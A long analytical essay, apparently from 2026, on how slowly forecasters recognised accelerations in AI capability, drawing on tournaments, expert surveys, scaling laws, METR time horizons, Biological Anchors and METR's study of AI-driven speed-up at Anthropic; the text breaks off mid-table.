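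The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, but show what would follow from a stated set of policies, and that governments later adopted stronger ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who reads a scenario as a prediction of policy. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole error, because the scenarios also included the agency's own assumptions about costs and the pace of construction. Investors and governments also often used the main scenario as a forecast. For that purpose, holding policy fixed means assuming there is no chance it will change, even after it has changed many times.

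The two cases call for different remedies. Better judgement could have done little to help productivity forecasters in 1997, because their figures were misleading about the direction of change. Solar analysts had good figures but needed to revise the growth rate in their scenarios in response to them.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

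| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Late recognition explains only part of this, because the participants made their forecasts two years before the main indices of AI capability steepened and could not have seen that change in any data. Some of their error may come from the later acceleration and some from underestimating the pace of progress at the time.

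*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions with clear answers from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Here too, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, so they did not consistently expect too little from AI. They may have underestimated what developers would achieve with the computing power and research available.

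### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers in four surveys when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. The forecast date moved only two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

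Nobody can score these dates yet, but the revisions are weak evidence that researchers revise too little. Changes to a well-made forecast should be hard to predict, and all three here went in the same direction. If either direction were equally likely each time, that would still happen a quarter of the time. The dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead, the date was 2098.

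Surveys are also slow. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had invited researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023, and it warns that frontier companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less there. A reader who took 2042 as the field's current view would have been relying on opinions from before the second acceleration.

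### The LEAP panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids much of that delay by surveying the same people every month. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and researchers at policy institutes, which means many of them don't build AI systems.

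That wave included a question about the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the annual chance were constant, it would be about 6%. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey closed. One early success does not refute the forecast, but few panellists can have expected it so soon.

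A coding forecast was overtaken even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* summarises the survey of November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, a commenter on the article pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of only 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right about one time in twenty. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than this result suggests.

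METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Both are close to the 3.5 hours that would result if the horizon doubled every 207 days, METR's long-run rate. Doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate of the rate since 2024, would give about 11 hours.

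Both medians therefore match the old rate almost exactly, three months after METR had published the faster one. Both of METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace. The panellists may have had other reasons for their caution, such as METR's shortage of long tasks or an expected slowdown. Still, forecasters who had not yet accepted the change of rate would have given the same answers. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

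LEAP's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are forecasts of when experts will agree that it exists. In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree on this before 2100 and, if so, expected it to happen in 2050. Anyone who expects experts to recognise AGI late should therefore give a later date than for AGI itself. The institute revised its first LEAP report because of an error over a question framed in this way, according to an update beneath its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

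### Domain experts and superforecasters

Experts' initial forecasts about AI were closer to the truth than those of superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and also found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they say "six months", readers should expect six to 18 months, and admits to having also made forecasts that were too slow.

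Expertise alone may not explain this lead. In the 2022 tournament, experts also predicted faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field, which improves their scores when progress speeds up and lowers them when it falls short. Across all questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

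Superforecasters have since revised further. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the groups. Superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI (2047) and for an 80% time horizon of eight hours (2028 compared with 2030).

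The superforecasters' larger revision suggests that generalists without a detailed theory of AI can abandon a slow forecast fairly quickly. It does not prove that superforecasters respond better to evidence, since their earlier forecasts were further off. They may find it harder to revise a forecast about their own skill. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's views on when AI would match superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the word "bullish". An analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

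### Famous misses and false alarms

People remember the forecasts of the baby boom, the productivity revival and solar power because they failed so visibly. When a forecaster keeps to the old trend and the apparent change fades, the forecast rarely becomes a case study. Famous misses therefore make waiting look worse than it is, and they don't show how often an earlier alarm would have been false.

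A different selection of forecasts makes forecasters look too fast rather than too slow. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four gave dates that were too early, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions attract attention by promising a great deal soon, so this sample favours forecasts that are too fast.

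Researchers measuring false alarms would need a list of questions fixed in advance, including many on which nothing dramatic happened, and a record of every time a forecaster announced a change. Economic forecasting has long archives of estimates, but these seldom record whether a forecaster meant a revision as a change of trend or a routine adjustment. A simple count of false alarms would also miss cases where a forecaster was partly right. The CBO raised its estimate of long-run productivity growth to 2.7% in 2001 and lowered it to 2.2% a year later, after a recession. It had been right that growth was faster but wrong about how much faster.

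The 2022 tournament comes closest to such a list, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule. The median did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

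## Whether following scaling curves delays recognition

Extending the current trend is a reasonable way to forecast, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did no better. But a forecaster who relies on it assumes that the rate of progress will stay the same, and so seems bound to recognise a change late. This seems especially true of people who follow scaling curves, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it.

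### What a scaling law holds fixed

The simplest scaling law for pretraining is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting unseen text, and C is the computing power (compute) used in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect predictor could not always know which word a writer will choose next. A sets how much of the loss training can remove, and α sets how quickly extra compute removes it. Researchers estimate E, A and α from a series of smaller models, then use the curve to predict the loss of a larger one.

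Suppose E is 0.5, the loss today is 1.0 and α is 0.1. Quadrupling compute every year multiplies the removable part of the loss by 4^(−0.1), or about 0.87, each year. The loss falls to 0.935 after one year, 0.879 after two and 0.830 after three. Each year's improvement is smaller than the last, even though compute grows at a steady rate.

The scaling law describes one training recipe and one measure. The recipe includes the model's architecture, the mix of training data and the split of compute between model size and amount of training text. The measure includes the test text and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model predicts. If a developer changes any of these, the law's old constants may no longer apply.

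Forecasters often account for better training recipes by counting "effective compute". If a new recipe reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, they count each unit of compute as three. This keeps the formula usable after an improvement but does not predict the next one. No accepted theory predicts when the relation between compute and loss should fail. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea and colleagues (2025) observe that scaling laws predict loss well but do not explain how scale lowers it.

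### Three practices that people treat as one

"Following the curves" can mean different things. A laboratory uses the formula above to predict the loss of its next model from the compute it plans to use, whatever the release date. A forecaster who extends the ECI or time horizon trend plots capability against release date, without including compute. That trend stays straight only as long as compute, recipes and post-training together keep producing the same gain per year.

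The third practice is to date a milestone from compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone needs and how fast effective compute is growing, then divides the first by the second on a logarithmic scale. This requires more assumptions than the other two practices, and an error in any assumption moves the date.

One kind of curve can break without the others changing. If a developer opens a huge data centre ahead of schedule, the loss falls faster per year even though L(C) has not changed. If developers learn to get more out of the same base model after pretraining, capability rises faster even though the loss stays the same, which is close to what happened in 2024.

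### How old data dilute a new rate

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for five years and then every 4 months for one year. In that last year it grows eightfold, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. An ordinary straight-line fit to all six years, with evenly spaced data, still gives a doubling time of about 6.6 months.

With rates in doublings per month, the fitted rate is

fitted rate = old rate + (new rate − old rate) × (3d² − 2d³)

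where d is the share of the whole period that lies after the break. When d is small, the weight on the new rate is roughly 3d², so it starts near zero and grows slowly.

| Years at the new rate, after five at the old | Weight on the new rate | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 20% | 6.1 months |
| 3 | 32% | 5.7 months |
| 5 | 50% | 5.1 months |

After the first year at the new rate, a forecaster who extends the fitted line for another year will predict a horizon about four times too short. One who starts from the latest score and applies the fitted rate will still predict a horizon 2.3 times too short. Including more history makes the error larger, although a longer history normally makes an estimate more reliable.

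In practice, older data dilute the new rate less, because developers now release models more often. Of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and November 2025, 11 came out after the estimated break in April 2024. Dilution is a more serious problem when forecasters adopt a published long-run rate and adjust it by judgement.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes such a forecast. Its author expected a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026 if the trend since 2019 continued. Because the recent doubling time might have been shorter, they raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

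That was a small adjustment. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. At METR's long-run rate of doubling every 207 days, the horizon would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026. At the rate METR's original task set gave for the period since 2024, doubling every 109 days, it would reach about 62 hours. A forecaster who weighted the two rates equally on a logarithmic scale would have forecast 34 hours. The median forecast of 24 hours implies a weight of only about a fifth on the faster rate, and even the 80th percentile was well below 62 hours.

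Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated 12-hour horizon, came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The author did not take the estimate literally, but at the long-run rate, horizons would not have reached 12 hours until late August.

### A curve that tracks the wrong quantity

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The losses are log-perplexities on a part of OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely options.

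Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. But over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2, and the growth rate of the best ECI score nearly doubled.

Pachocki's list of the measure's limits explains the difference. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. Someone who judged AI progress by pretraining loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped, just when measures of capability were rising fastest. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has used this metric for years as its main measure of pretraining progress. OpenAI's staff also knew about their reasoning models, so they had evidence of what the loss left out. Outsiders had no loss record until November 2026, but many judged progress by how much better each larger model was, which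 is a rough version of the same test.

A curve can also combine developers who are moving at different speeds. The writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 break in the ECI was an acceleration by OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. Epoch AI's December 2025 scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose 2.5 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and almost 22 in the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's best score rose by roughly 12 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, though Claude 2's score is very uncertain. Anthropic's record alone would therefore have shown no change to recognise in 2024, and a forecaster following only the combined record could not see that the change was so far limited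 to one company and might still reach another.

### How long it took to recognise the 2024 acceleration

The table covers the period from the estimated start of the 2024 acceleration to the two analyses that convinced most people who follow these trends that it had happened.

| Date | Event | Months since the break |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Epoch AI's estimated breakpoint in the ECI | 0 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models | 5 |
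| Late 2024 | Headlines announce that scaling is dead | about 7 |
| March 2025 | METR suggests that time horizons may be growing faster | 11 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI reports that ECI growth has nearly doubled | 20 |
| January 2026 | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 | 21 |

Epoch AI's best estimate of when the acceleration began is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, so its report came between 16 and 33 months after the change. The best estimate is also five months before the release of the reasoning models that supposedly caused the acceleration. As a possible explanation, a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning, before any model produced long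 chains of reasoning.

Nobody could have seen a break in April 2024. On Epoch AI's scores, the record had risen by only 1.5 points in the thirteen months since GPT-4. Progress at the frontier appeared to have slowed, and that impression was still fresh in the autumn. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines then declared scaling dead, after reports that companies no longer saw sufficient returns from increasing pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm those headlines.

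The reports were roughly right about pretraining at OpenAI, judging by the losses the company published two years later. The mistake was to treat a slowdown in one input as a slowdown in AI. In December 2024, within weeks of the headlines, o1 raised the ECI record by almost 6 points to 142. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) still listed whether returns to pretraining were mostly gone as an open question. The alternative was that GPT-4.5 had too little extra compute and too little good reinforcement learning to show what pretraining could do.

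In March 2025, METR's time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues reported a long-run doubling time of about seven months, but said that it might have been only three to five months since 2024. Caution about the faster rate was reasonable because only six models supported it and the newest result was close to what the old rate predicted. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. Doubling every 207 days, that would have reached 58 minutes by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released with a horizon of 56 minutes. Recent progress looked fast partly because it followed a lull.

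Epoch AI's scores also give a rough idea of when its test could first have detected an acceleration. The test compares a single line through the record-setting models with two joined segments, using the BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar score with a lighter penalty for extra parameters. With only the eleven records set by the end of 2024, an upward bend in 2024 scores no better than the straight line on either criterion. The best-fitting bend in those records is a slowdown in 2022. An upward bend first scores better than the straight line on both criteria when o3 is added in April 2025, and then only narrowly.

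Epoch AI reported the break twenty months after it happened. For roughly the first twelve months, the data could not support the finding, even on scores that Epoch AI calculated later with more benchmarks. The evidence grew over the other eight months, but Epoch AI also had to build the index, which it introduced only in 2025. The wait for data was long largely because the early scores were uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4, for example, runs from 115 to 133, so the old trend line was a poor baseline.

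The December result was far from conclusive. The later slope was 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the two-segment line scored better on the AIC in 90% of the samples and on the BIC in about 80%. The Bayes factor was 5.7 in favour of the two-segment line, so a forecaster who had thought a break 20% likely should have raised that to about 59%. Epoch AI did not compare the two-segment line with smooth exponential growth until April 2026, in its test of four measures.

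In the meantime, single results had persuaded some people that there was no faster trend. METR measured a time horizon of 113 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong user concluded from this that the "faster exponential" had not held up, but conceded that it was one data point. Someone objected in a reply that the comparison mixed developers, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had already reached 137 minutes and Anthropic's models had been improving from a lower level. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's result.

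Others accepted the acceleration and expected it to end. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculated that if a temporary boost from reinforcement learning stopped soon, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubted that the latest training methods would lead quickly to human-like learning, because companies were still paying to build separate training environments for skills such as using a browser or Excel. A forecaster could recognise the faster trend and still decline to extend it for either of these reasons.

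Once a rate has made headlines, people repeat it without checking which years it covers. On 25 February 2026, four weeks after METR revised the recent rate in Time Horizon 1.1, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still gave readers the old one, saying that, according to METR, AI gets twice as good roughly every seven months.

### Biological Anchors

The best-known attempt to use compute to forecast when AI would reach a milestone is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra made five guesses at the compute needed to train an AI system as capable as a person, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average. Cotra then estimated how quickly effective compute was growing and calculated when it would reach that amount. The median date for AGI was in the early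 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander now considers a date in the 2050s implausible, although most of the report's premises have held up. Cotra correctly expected progress to come from building ever larger computers. Drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, Alexander finds that Cotra was also close on how fast companies would raise spending and how fast the price of compute would fall.

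The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while later estimates put it at about 200%. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year at the lower rate and almost 11-fold at the higher one. A milestone that needed a trillion times today's effective compute would take 18 years at the lower rate and under 12 at the higher one.

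Cotra's main evidence for algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. By 2019 the best method could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, which implied that the required compute had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time, partly because researchers optimise directly for narrow, well-defined problems and might make slower progress towards something as broad as AGI. A 30% annual increase in efficiency corresponds to a halving about every 32 months. The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

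The estimate of algorithmic progress seems to have been too low from the start. Nothing in the retrospective suggests that progress suddenly accelerated after 2020, so this was not a failure to notice a break in the trend. Cotra had warned that the estimate was the part of the model that had received the least attention, and by 2022 had moved the median date to 2040. The case still resembles late recognition, because an input estimated once, from a different kind of task, continued to determine the forecast. Readers who watched only total compute would have found the forecast on track, because the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

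*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this is too lenient on the report, because the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI requires, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. If so, better estimates of growth rates would only have produced a more precise date for reaching an arbitrary amount of compute. Alexander thinks the anchors fit the progress since 2020 fairly well. Nobody can settle the dispute until there is a system that people agree to call AGI. Until then, the lesson about growth rates is better supported, because forecasters can check those rates against data every year.

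### How a baseline helps

A forecaster needs an expected value to judge how surprising a new result is. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration by drawing trend lines, and the tentative finding in March 2025 also came from METR's trend chart. People who relied on their impressions of each new model recognised the change later, if anything. In late 2024 they were disappointed by pretraining and had no measure of how much the reasoning models had added.

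Trend lines also protected forecasters against reports of a slowdown. By December 2024, o1 had scored 142 on the ECI. A forecaster who believed the headlines and expected no further progress would have predicted 142 for November 2025. One who ignored both the headlines and the new evidence of acceleration, and extended the old rate of about 8 points a year, would have predicted 150. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, so the second forecaster would have missed the acceleration but been wrong by 4 points instead of 12.

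Sceptics can also misuse a baseline. In May 2026 Marcus cited a chart by Naam as showing that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the ECI trend, and took this as a reason for calm. How reassuring this is depends on which years the trend covers, so anyone making the claim should state them. If the line is drawn through the records since 2024, a model on it shows no new acceleration, but it does show that the faster progress of those years is continuing.

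Within a laboratory, the formula L(C), which predicts loss from compute, can give an earlier warning than any chart of capability over time. Researchers there know how much compute they have used and can compare the loss with the prediction as soon as training ends, or even during it. If the formula usually predicts loss closely, a single model with a much lower loss than predicted is strong evidence of a better recipe. An outsider would have to wait for several releases to reach the same conclusion.

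### The fall in loss in 2026

Pretraining loss, which had been flat during the first acceleration, fell much faster during the second. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two line segments to OpenAI's 13 published losses for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the newest internal model out of the fit.

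The difference matters for planning. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range takes five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

If compute grows steadily, a scaling law cannot produce such a bend, because the yearly fall in loss gradually shrinks. To move seven times as fast from the same point on the same curve, a developer would have to raise the yearly growth factor of compute to the seventh power. If pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 16,000-fold, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow 17-fold, and a company that had neglected pretraining and then moved to much larger computers might manage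 that for a year. We therefore cannot tell from the loss record alone whether OpenAI found a better recipe or moved faster along the old curve. Figures for the compute used to train each model would help to separate the two.

Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to designing the most recent models. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, someone who had fitted L(C) correctly but assumed that compute and recipes would keep improving at their 2023 to 2025 pace would have expected far too little progress.

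There are also reasons to doubt the data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The text comes from a single codebase, so a developer could lower the loss on it by training on more code of a similar style, without improving the model's predictions of other text as much.

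Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens. Each token would then carry more information and be harder to predict, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. A loss that stayed near 0.91 would represent real progress. The flat stretch after GPT-4 could therefore be partly an artefact, and the contrast with 2026 smaller than it looks. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 cannot explain why the loss began to fall faster two years later. An artefact could explain that only if it affected the 2026 models in particular.

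Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a plausible score for a model from another company, but one model cannot confirm the shape of a curve. Results for OpenAI's whole series on a larger and more varied set of text would test Ord's suspicion better.

Relying on the curve did not delay this recognition. METR published its analysis two days after OpenAI released the data, although the estimated break was nine months old by then. Outsiders were late because they did not have the data, and the curve made the change obvious once they did.

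### Which uses cause the delay

Forecasters are slowest to notice a change of pace when they keep refitting one straight line to the whole history. In the example of the 7-month and 4-month doublings, the last score is 1.3 doublings above a line fitted before the break, but only 0.9 doublings above a line refitted to all six years, because the new data pull that line upwards. Refitting shrinks the gap by almost a third and still leaves the slope nearly unchanged. Forecasters can avoid this by keeping the old line for comparison and using other methods, such as shorter fitting windows, to make the forecast.

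Pretraining loss delays recognition when people use it as a measure of AI progress in general, as happened from 2023 to 2025. It is useful when read alongside a capability index. If capability rises faster while loss is flat, the cause is probably post-training or how people use the models, and a forecaster can ask how long that source of progress will last. If loss also falls faster, the base models themselves are improving. A forecaster who in 2025 expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning matured would have had good reason to reconsider after seeing the 2026 losses, without waiting for conclusive capability scores.

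Forecasts that use compute to date a milestone are the slowest to correct, because the milestone is years away and no single result contradicts them. But their users can still check each input separately. Biological Anchors, for example, needed growth rates for spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, and new estimates of all three appeared long before anyone could test its date for AGI.

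## The acceleration of 2025–2026 and when experts recognised it

OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in early 2026, judging by their pretraining loss. The best evidence about finished models comes from Anthropic, where METR found that capabilities had been growing about twice as fast since October 2025. METR published this finding on 5 November 2026, thirteen months after the estimated start of the acceleration. During those months, one well-known group of forecasters moved its forecast dates later, then earlier, then hardly at all, and finally earlier by years.

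### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR wrote about 100 pages. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

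The published case relies mainly on the AECI, for which METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the study on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and fewer models, and that almost every version gave a speed-up of about two.

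METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted material. Most of the project's staff came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Before the study, they thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in compute.

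METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that help from AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The break in the trend also falls around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. If AI gradually took over from other causes, the acceleration has no single starting date, and October 2025 is only the breakpoint that best fits the data.

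According to METR's caveats, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the estimate may be too high because the AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, or because the AECI has at times understated practical gains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Naam's figures for real assignments suggest that the AECI may instead overstate practical gains. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in the conclusion.

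### Anthropic's threshold and its own estimates

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety plans. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to stronger safety measures as models become more capable, includes a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

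| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, system card for Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
| August | Anthropic, risk report | less than 2 |
| About late September | Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| November | METR | 1.9 |

In August Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Rodriguez reports that METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure could be so close to 2.

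The acceleration is hard to judge partly because a doubling in the pace of research can mean twice the past pace or twice what the pace would be now without AI. METR's central estimates put Anthropic's present pace at 1.9 times the old one and attribute 80% of the increase to AI. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic is therefore almost at a doubling by the first comparison but well short of one by the second. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, research would be twice as fast as it would be without AI only when the total pace was about 2.7 times the old one.

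Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Later in November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It was still evaluating the implications.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

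The AI Futures Project is the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It publishes regular forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, which makes it possible to follow their views through the whole period. The forecasts concern several milestones, and comparisons go wrong if a reader mixes them up:

- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
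- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research as a whole.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR later dated the start of the acceleration to two months before the release. However, the three-to-five-year difference is between the outputs of two models, and Lifland's personal forecast had already been later than the old model's.

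Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The table shows its median AC forecasts beside the SAR forecast Lifland announced in November.

| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median |
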